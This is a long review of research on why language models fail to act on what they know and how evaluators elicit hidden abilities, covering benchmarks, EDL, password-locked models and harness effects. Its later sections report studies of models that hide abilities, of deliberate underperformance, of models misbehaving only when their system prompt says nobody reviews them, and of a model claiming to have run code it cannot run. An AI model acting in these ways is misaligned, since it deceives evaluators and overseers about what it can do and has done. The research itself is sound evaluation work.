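Not all models have this weakness. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8%, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came from misreading the history.

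#### Acting on irrelevant facts

Clef instead often acted on true facts that none of the rules mentioned. Removing the irrelevant facts from the history raised its accuracy from about 59% to 92%, but raised JEV's by only 8 points. On the main benchmark, the two systems made similar numbers of errors after reading correctly, so the overall score would not have shown this difference.

#### Choosing the next sub-goal

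The household simulator has no list of rules. Suppose the task is to put a hot mug on a table, and the agent is holding a cold one. The relevant facts include what the agent is holding, whether it has been heated and where the microwave is. The next *sub-goal* is to go to the microwave. Li and colleagues worked out the facts and the sub-goal for each of 644 household situations and added them to the prompt. The table shows accuracy without help, in percent, and the change with each kind of help, in percentage points.

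| System | Accuracy without help | Correct facts | Correct sub-goal | Both | The system's own facts and sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 71.6 | +5.3 | +16.3 | +21.3 | +6.4 |
| Torchcast-27B | 48.6 | +15.5 | +27.5 | +34.6 | +6.4 |
| Clef-27B | 80.6 | +0.9 | +5.9 | +5.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | −0.6 | +6.4 | +8.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 |

Adding correct facts to the prompt helped JEV little because it could already read most of them for itself. It answered between 97% and 100% of the main factual questions correctly, but named the right sub-goal in only 67% of situations. Unlike a list of facts, a sub-goal narrows down what to do next by ruling out most of the permitted actions.

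For the same reason, a correct sub-goal gives away part of the answer. The 16-point gain measures how much JEV loses by not settling on the right sub-goal, but it overstates what JEV could do without outside help. JEV gained 6.4 points when the researchers supplied its own answers about the facts and the sub-goal. In 37% of its errors, JEV had named every fact and the sub-goal correctly in separate requests but still chose the wrong action. These cases are the closest in the household test to a true knowing-doing gap.

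Gemma's errors were different. Even with the facts and the sub-goal in the prompt, it often chose the right kind of action for the wrong object. Extra facts could also mislead it. When Gemma had seen one needed object but another was still missing, adding a correct list of unsearched places reduced its accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%, because it searched instead of fetching the object it had seen.

Answers to the sub-goal question need cautious interpretation. GPT-6.1 matched the expected sub-goal in only 35% of situations but chose the right action in 95%, so it evidently doesn't need to name the sub-goal as the researchers define it to act correctly. The study also tested single decisions, mostly by systems that can't write out any reasoning, so its results may not carry over to agents that think before each action.

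### How a decision forms during reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied an agent that does reason first. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models Ma and Hewitt tested. It has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, and it sees the whole map at every step. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

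The researchers used probes to estimate the model's *belief*, meaning the probabilities that its internal states imply for where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They also estimated how much the model values each situation, by finding the values that best explain the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is then

R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken,

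with both expectations calculated from the estimated belief. Suppose the belief gives an 80% chance to situation A and 20% to situation B. Moving left is worth 2 in A and nothing in B, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving up is worth 1 in both. If the agent moves up, R is 0.6.

A model can also lose value because it is unsure which situation it is in. If the agent in the example knew its situation, it could move left in A and up in B, for an expected value of 1.8, which is 0.2 more than the best single move gives. The researchers call this 0.2 the value of perfect information and add it to R to get the total loss.

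| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by over 40%, but the estimate of the model's situation became less precise. The probe's prediction of the exact position was correct 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

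The size of this improvement is uncertain. The researchers fitted one set of values to the model's internal states before reasoning and another to those after it, so the two gaps are on different scales. The values also predicted the model's moves poorly, getting 29% of held-out moves right before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. A method that can hardly predict an agent's moves will find many of them inconsistent, so part of the gap before reasoning may come from the method. In situations the probes had not seen in training, the gap started smaller and fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

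#### Changes of mind without new facts

The researchers got more direct evidence by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning, forcing it to choose a move, and asking about its situation in separate requests. Its preferred move changed 682 times in this sample, but at least one of its six answers about the current situation switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so the model went wrong without losing track of any of the facts it was asked about.

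Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. These cases illustrate the knowing-doing gap, but the paper doesn't report how often they occur.

The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also announced its choice in the text, it usually did so several hundred tokens after the preference had settled. Later text could still change the preference. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where its confidence was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time.

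Changing the internal states had much less effect. The researchers pushed the states towards a particular move at a location where a probe could read how decided the model was. The model made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Probes can therefore read information at a place where editing the states barely affects the action, at least with the edits the researchers tried.

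GPT-OSS-20B followed a sentence that someone else had inserted, while Gemma2 27B ignored its own calculations. One possible reason is that the inserted sentence named a move, whereas Gemma2 still had to turn its UCB scores into a choice of button. Unlike Gemma2, GPT-OSS-20B had also learned to reason in post-training. Nobody has run both tests on the same model.

### Models that misjudge their own chances

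An agent can also act consistently on a false belief about itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success at a task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

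The researchers also had models decide whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, but they lost out because those estimates were too high. For example, if success earns one point and failure loses one, a model that puts its chance of success at 80% will accept the task and expect to gain 0.6 points. If its true chance is 40%, it will lose 0.2 points on average. This differs from the bandit experiment, where the model calculated correctly but didn't act on the result.

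After seeing their own failures in the prompt, only some of the models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, and reasoning models did no better than the others. A model that wrongly estimates that it has succeeded may stop too early, without checking its work.

### Models that stop early

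In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near that size they began to reason less, even though they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely changed the size at which they failed. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

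Lawsen (2025) replied, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that much of the collapse came from the test. A full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, too many to fit within the output limit, and some models stopped early after writing that the pattern continued. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet the test counted every answer to those versions as a failure. In a few informal trials, models did well when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs instead of the moves themselves.

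These objections explain only part of the failure. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. That is well within the limit, yet the models were already failing at around that size. They also often failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. But a long list of moves is a harsh test of whether a model has a procedure. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time. The models in this dispute date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are out of date, but it is still hard to tell a slip or an early stop from a missing ability.

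If a model stops early because it defaults to short answers, asking for more effort might be enough to fix the problem. In Ben Miller's informal trials, correct answers to multiplication problems rose from 4 of 12 to 12 of 12 when the prompt demanded full effort and checking. This evidence is weak because Miller made four runs and discarded one, and the chat interfaces he used may have run a calculator or a program without showing it. The forum where he submitted his post rejected it through an automatic filter. A demand for checking also tells the model how to proceed, so even a careful replication would not show whether the improvement came from more effort or a better method.

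## Revealing an ability or adding one

Ben Miller's demand for checking may have supplied a method rather than revealed an existing ability, and the same doubt applies to any gain in a score. The difference between an access condition and the default is evidence of the model's own ability only if the help did not supply that ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

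In practice, most help in a prompt falls somewhere between revealing an ability and adding one. For example, a list of 20 French words with their translations might show a model what kind of answer the user wants, or it might teach it those words.

### Four tests

Researchers can check in several ways whether help revealed an ability or added one. In a *content test*, they look for anything in the help that would let a newcomer do the task. A dictionary contains such information, but an instruction to act as a translator doesn't. In a *size test*, they measure how much training data or how many changed parameters the gain required, since a few dozen numbers can't hold a dictionary. In a *transfer test*, they see whether the gain extends to questions the help didn't cover. If 20 translated words in a prompt improve a model's translation of thousands of others, the prompt can't have taught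 it those others. In a *comparison test*, they give the same help to a model that lacks the ability. If that model gains just as much, the help supplied the ability.

The table applies these tests to five kinds of help.

| Help | Content | Size | Transfer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying again | None | No training | Works on any question | A random guesser gains too |
| A worked method | Contains the method | No training | Depends on how widely the method applies | A model gains if it can follow the steps, even if it had no method |
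| Room for thinking | None | No training | Works on many kinds of question | A model that lacks the facts gains little |
| A calculator | Does the arithmetic | No training | Works on any calculation | A model that can't multiply gains too |
| Light fine-tuning | Contains solved cases | Can be measured | Can be measured | Can be measured |

The evidence that prompting reveals an ability rather than adding one is strongest for giving a model room to think. Gekhman and colleagues found that filler text improved factual recall although it contained no relevant facts. On WikiProfile, thinking helped Gemini-3-Pro far more than Gemma3 1B, which had stored few of the facts.

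Giving a model a calculator adds an ability rather than revealing one. But a model that solves a word problem with one has still worked out which numbers to multiply, so it deserves credit for setting up the problem, though not for the arithmetic.

Prompts that demonstrate a method are harder to judge because an ability has parts. In the sliding-tile test, a prompt demonstrating a search method helped GPT-5-Thinking but not Llama 3.1 8B, so the prompt can't have supplied everything the task requires. If GPT-5-Thinking could already keep track of the board but got the strategy from the prompt, its gain came partly from elicitation and partly from teaching. The comparison test would need a model that can track the board but has no strategy.

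### Counting the information in the training

Researchers can quantify the size test for fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a model takes from its training examples and can use on new questions.

They describe the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers to which the model gives higher probability. An answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with 50% probability takes 1 bit and one with 99% probability takes about 0.015. After each answer, both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has the trained model, and the total length of the messages is the amount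 of information the answers gave it.

Some of that length is of no use on new questions. To remove it, the researchers subtract what the same number of fresh answers would cost with the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before training on it, L is the finished model's average loss on an answer it hasn't seen, and EDL stands for *excess description length*. If the answers are random, the loss on each new answer is as high at the end of training as at the start, so EDL is about zero however long the training lasts.

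Two imaginary models, Quick and Slow, both begin at chance on the same yes-or-no task. Quick gives the right answer a probability of 99% after training on one example. Slow stays at 50% until it has trained on 50 examples, then jumps to 99%. The table shows their EDL, in bits, for training runs of different lengths.

| Training examples | Quick, total | Quick, per example | Slow, total | Slow, per example |
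|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 49.3 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.3 | 0.49 |

After 100 examples both models score 99%, so you can't distinguish them by accuracy. But Quick needed about one bit to get there and Slow needed 49. The number of bits per example also falls from the start for Quick, while for Slow it rises before it falls. Donoway and colleagues treat Quick's results as signs of elicitation and Slow's as signs of teaching.

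Their explanation for the quick pattern is that a model with several suitable responses only has to learn which one the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one solved example shows which. A task the model has to learn from scratch may have many separate parts, and the model can't answer new questions well until the examples have covered most of those parts.

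The best evidence for the measure comes from an intervention in which the researchers knew whether the model had the ability, because they had taught it. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that depended on it changed from the slow pattern to the quick one and needed 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same two patterns across several model families and tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions, and finds that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

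A small EDL doesn't always mean the model already had the ability, because a simple new rule, such as answering "yes" whenever a question ends in a number, also fits into a few bits. The argument is strongest for abilities that take far more bits to describe than the model absorbed. If each of 10,000 French words had 1,000 plausible translations, the dictionary would take about 100,000 bits, and a model that translated them all after absorbing 50 bits must have had nearly all of it already.

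The EDL for the same model and data can also change with training settings such as the learning rate, so comparisons need to keep those settings fixed. Learning the expected format adds a burst of bits early in training, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the words of the answer itself. So far the theory covers training on example answers but not reinforcement learning.

### Training a few random parameters

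Researchers can also limit how much training could possibly add by changing very few of the model's parameters. An earlier paper from partly the same group, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), uses full fine-tuning as the reference point and measures how much of its benefit a smaller change recovers:

share recovered = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before).

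Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the total in models with billions. The pattern held across model families and sizes, and for reasoning models.

If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about 200 letters of plain text. That is too short for an arithmetic textbook, so for the lower figure the ability must have come mostly from the untouched parameters. The higher figure, 10,000 parameters, gives a looser limit of 20,000 letters, enough for a short set of instructions or a small dictionary.

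The recovered half may also come from learning the answer format, which is less interesting than a gain in reasoning or knowledge. The model started with no training beyond text prediction, and such models lose many points just because they don't answer in the expected form, as Yue and colleagues saw with their base models. Training a hundred parameters might be enough to teach a model to give the answer and stop. To separate this effect from reasoning or knowledge, the model would have to be scored before the added training with a prompt that already gets it to answer in the right format.

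### Abilities that researchers have hidden

The surest way to test whether a search can uncover an ability is to try it on a model known to have it, such as a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing, then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

Prompting didn't raise accuracy, whether it used solved examples or a few simple tricks for getting round a model's training. Guesses at the password helped only when they contained something very close to it. However, the researchers hadn't designed the models to test prompting, and they didn't try the more elaborate methods.

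Fine-tuning succeeded with very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so these results pass the size test. They also pass the transfer test in maths, where demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, restored accuracy in the others.

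Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because there may be no one who can demonstrate the task as well as the model can do it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to judge answers but not to write them. It often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the problems that the locked model rarely produced good solutions for training to reward.

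In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on locked models and on a second kind they had built to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the resistant kind. Prompting can therefore reveal a hidden ability, but failed prompting is weaker evidence than failed fine-tuning that the ability is absent. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

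An ability that nobody planted may be harder to recover than the ones hidden in the locked models. The training that hid those models' good answers also taught them to produce those answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this made the answers easier to recover. When they trained very small models from scratch in the locked state, unlocking took two to four times as many demonstrations. The difference matters to testers partly because a model that underperformed on purpose would look like a locked one from the outside.

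#### Models that differ only in what they hide

Full fine-tuning is also weak as evidence because it can succeed on a model with no hidden behaviour. To deal with this, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made pairs of models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. In each pair, one version of Qwen3-8B misbehaved, for instance by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. The control version always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the opening of the model's reply for it, produced the bad behaviour equally often in both versions.

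The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, without the system prompt that triggers it, and let the training change only 5% of the parameters. For all five behaviours, the version that already had the behaviour learned to show it faster. When training could change too few parameters, neither version learned anything. When it could change all of them, the difference mostly disappeared. A tester who had used ordinary fine-tuning would have seen both versions misbehave and might have concluded that both had been hiding the behaviour.

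The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if in distress after a long exchange. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters in an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, brought out nearly as much of this behaviour as training all of them. Training the same fraction had much less effect in two models of similar size that don't show the behaviour.

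In a weaker version of the test, Kane and colleagues compared behaviours within one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the adapter trained, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for this behaviour. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search over prompts had never found in the model. The contrast fits the theory, but a developer's safety training could also make recommending hard drugs difficult for any model to learn.

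This research concerns tendencies rather than abilities, since all these models can write an angry reply. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, and its error rates are unknown. In one comparison it missed a planted behaviour, because even the model trained to leave tasks unfinished was slow to learn this from the examples. The design is still the right one for testing abilities, because the best comparison model is a copy that differs only in the ability under test.

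### One model, two harnesses

A harness, the software that runs around a model, can change the model's score without changing its parameters or adding information about the task. It is the hardest case to classify as revealing an ability or adding one, because the software does part of what a person would do with memory and attention.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same OpenAI model under two different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private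 reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. The table shows the percentage scores at each level of reasoning effort and the difference in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
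| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points even with both harnesses fixed.

#### The case for counting it as the model's own

OpenAI had argued before Astra's release that the standard harness handicaps its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much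 output. OpenAI's own products use these settings, and its models trained with them.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the four tests mostly support it. Neither setting contains anything about the games or involves training. ARC Prize ran Astra on games that aren't public, so it is unlikely that anyone had fitted the settings to them. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, so the settings alone don't produce a high score. This comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and OpenAI ran that test.

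#### The case for crediting the system

In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, whereas a customer buys a model. It notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%.

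That criticism of the comparison is right, but whether the adapter reveals an ability or adds one is a separate question. The answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the standard harness, deciding what to write down is part of the task, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage it. On that view, the adapter does part of the task for the model. If the test is meant to measure only the ability to work out unfamiliar games, then forgetting is an obstacle unrelated to that ability, like the poor motor control that hid what Firestone's babies knew. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with the conditions for each.

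Testing the adapter's two features separately could show what each contributed. Much of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the history, because it still added 61.5 points with reasoning off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve.

#### When the harness supplies more

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. However, the model deserves more of the credit here than it would for using a calculator, because it wrote the programs itself and the harness only ran them.

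Some claims cannot be divided this way. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' own harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. The figure comes from the vendor, which doesn't make clear which games it used. Developers can adjust a harness to fit public games, and a result obtained that way fails the transfer test.

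Changing the harness doesn't always have a large effect. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared programming harnesses and found that the share of tasks a model solved differed by at most 8 percentage points, though the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. METR, which tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, reported in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that neither of these harnesses, built by the models' developers, beat its own defaults with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. One of those defaults is little more than a loop that lets the model act and shows it the result. A better harness seems to help a great deal when the default one discards something the task requires, and much less otherwise.

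### Allowing for what a test has missed

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities can't wait until these arguments are settled. If a model could help with an attack once someone connects it to the right software, the danger is the same whether the software revealed the ability or added it. Evaluators therefore have to allow for kinds of help they didn't think of when they designed their tests.

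One method is to add a safety margin, which METR (2024) proposed to cover gains in ability that could come after a test if the developer keeps improving the model or someone steals it and works on it. To roughly estimate how large the margin should be, METR built a series of agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and measured how much their scores rose with OpenAI's later training and with modest extra work by the testers. The models are long out of date, and the sizes of those gains probably are too, but testers can repeat the exercise with any new model.

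METR also words some conclusions to cover more than the model it tested. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate out of control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could check whether the new model stayed within that judgement, and found that it did. METR estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

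The AI Security Institute matches its searches to particular kinds of attacker. A failed search therefore supports a claim about one kind of attacker, such as "a novice is unlikely to get this out of the model", and a claim about an expert team needs a different search. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also treats part of the problem as a comparison of labour and skills. It discusses two ways to search: prompting a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and fine-tuning the model for the particular dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because the same version can be used for many tests.

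#### Why a failed search proves so little

Prompting cannot show that a model lacks an ability, since, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, a prompt that nobody has tried might still work. A password made of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10²⁰ possibilities, so a random search has almost no chance of finding it. For most users, an ability behind that password might as well not exist, but anyone who knows the password can use it.

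Fine-tuning is a stronger way to search for an ability, but it can still miss one if the demonstrations are poor or the model never produces an answer worth rewarding. A failed search is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the method usually finds abilities that are present. Testers can estimate how often it does so with locked models, in which researchers have planted a hidden ability. If a tester starts with a 50% probability that a model has an ability, and the search finds 90% of hidden abilities with no false alarms, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If the search finds only 30%, the probability is still 41% after a failure. If natural abilities are harder to recover than planted ones, the true probabilities after a failed search are higher.

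## How far the gaps can be predicted

A failed search would be easier to interpret if testers could predict the size of the gap. METR's safety margin relies on such a prediction.

Claims that a gap is predictable can meet three standards. The easiest to meet is a pattern within one study, such as a gap that shrinks as the tested models get larger. A harder one is a pattern that holds across *model families*, groups of models that a developer trains in a similar way at several sizes. The hardest is a correct prediction of the gap for models that researchers did not use to find the pattern.

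Some earlier findings hold across model families. For example, almost every model tested on WikiProfile had more trouble with reversed questions. But a pattern found in one set of models or tasks can fail to hold in another. The gain from asking for reasoning shrank once developers changed how they trained models, and how much models depended on wording varied widely between benchmarks.

### The extra demands of a test format

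Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. Psychologists call the added difficulty of speaking a *task demand*, because it makes the test harder but isn't part of the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* proposes that such demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. If so, the gap between easy and hard test formats should shrink as models grow.

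The researchers tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with picking the listed answer it rated most probable. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model with reading its probabilities directly. In three of the four areas, the gap was smaller in larger models and the trend was statistically significant, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046).

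Trick questions were the exception. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On such questions, larger models strongly favored the tempting answer. Small models slightly favored the correct one when the test compared only those two, but they often wrote neither. Their success in the comparison may show only that they had no tendency to give the tempting answer.

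The pattern also failed in some model families. In Pythia, the gap between writing and choosing stayed about the same at every size. On grammar, Pythia and OLMo models of every size did little better than chance when asked, so their gaps had little room to shrink.

Whether a gap shrinks can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a small model scores 70% in the easy format and 60% in the hard one, while a large model scores 95% and 90%. The gap falls from 10 points to 5. The researchers mostly used *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for accuracy p, which gives more weight to differences near 100%. On that scale, the gap in this example grows from 0.44 to 0.75. The shrinking gaps they found are therefore not just a result of scores approaching 100%.

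The easier format also revealed abilities earlier in training. The researchers tested ten saved versions of one OLMo model. Its results soon stopped improving when they read its word predictions directly, but kept catching up when they prompted it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a similar delay in small image generators. They trained a generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw small blue ones. They could make it do so by changing its internal values well before prompting worked. This may be a mechanism for the gap, but the evidence comes from toy models that don't process language.

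### Grammar in 101 languages

In October 2026, Chen and Jumelet's *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reported a much larger test. It covered 23 base models from six families and their post-trained versions, all with thinking turned off. The test used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The *direct* test checks whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The *prompted* test shows the model both sentences and tells it to pick one by replying 1 or 2. The gap is direct accuracy minus prompted accuracy.

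They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The best-resourced group contains seven languages, including English and Russian, with over 100 billion tokens each. The least-resourced contains 36, including Gothic and Warlpiri, with at most 10 million each. The table shows how the gap changed, in percentage points, from the smallest to the largest model in the five families with several sizes.

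| Family and sizes | Base, best-resourced | Post-trained, best-resourced | Base, least-resourced | Post-trained, least-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 47.3 → 7.0 | 22.8 → 3.8 | 12.1 → 11.9 | 3.5 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 44.3 → 0.3 | 7.8 → −6.6 | 13.7 → −0.6 | 6.8 → −4.2 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 45.2 → 35.2 | 37.5 → 23.3 | 11.9 → 14.0 | 9.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 30B | 38.1 → 8.0 | 32.3 → 7.4 | 11.8 → 7.4 | 10.8 → 8.5 |
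| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B to 35B | 23.3 → 1.1 | 30.0 → 0.3 | 11.9 → 2.0 | 12.2 → 3.9 |

In the best-resourced languages, the gap for Gemma 3 base models fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion, mostly because prompted accuracy rose. Across all 101 languages, the 1B model's prompted accuracy was 49.6%, no better than chance, while its direct accuracy was 77.3%.

In well-resourced languages, the largest model in each of the five families had a smaller gap than the smallest model, both before and after post-training. This supports the task-demand hypothesis. The pattern did not hold in the least-resourced languages, where the gap grew with model size for Llama 3 and hardly changed for the Gemma 3 base models.

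#### Why little-known languages have small gaps

Chen and Jumelet conclude that unexpressed grammatical knowledge occurs mainly in well-resourced languages, because in other languages the models have little such knowledge to begin with. Similarly, the smallest models had few recall failures on WikiProfile because they had little knowledge to recall.

Small gaps in these languages can still be large relative to the model's advantage over chance, since chance accuracy is 50% on both tests. In the least-resourced languages, the 27B Gemma 3 base model had a direct accuracy of 66.7%, about 17 points above chance, and its gap of 11.9 points was 71% of that advantage. In the best-resourced languages, its direct accuracy was 98.6%, and its gap of 7.0 points was only 14% of its advantage over chance. Chen and Jumelet correct for chance in this way when they measure the accuracy lost through post-training,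 but not when they measure the gap.

They also tried putting a short sentence in the test language before each test sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German". For the post-trained models, this raised direct accuracy by 2.8 points in the least-resourced languages for which they had a full translation, and by almost nothing in well-resourced ones. They conclude that prompting in the language itself brings out knowledge that was only weakly expressed. But for the largest post-trained models, across all languages, an English sentence naming the language raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the sentence in the language itself raised it by 2.3, so most of the benefit may come from telling the model which language to expect.

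#### Predicting a new family

A model's size isn't enough to predict its gap. Among six post-trained models with 3 to 5 billion parameters, each from a different family, the gap in well-resourced languages ranged from 8 to 33 points. If you use the published figures to estimate each model's gap as the average of the other five, the estimates are off by 12.5 points on average. That is still a large error, though smaller than the 19.8 points from assuming no gap. At around 30 billion parameters, prediction is easier because all four families have gaps between −7 and 8 points.

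Size can be a poor guide to the gap within a family too. Among Qwen 3's post-trained models, the gap was 33 points at 4B, 43 at 8B and 5 at 14B. A reasonable guess for the 8B model, based on the other two, would have been about 19. Its prompted answers were close to chance, whereas the 8B base model did 3 points better when prompted. Something in the post-training or in how the test presented the question evidently mattered more than size.

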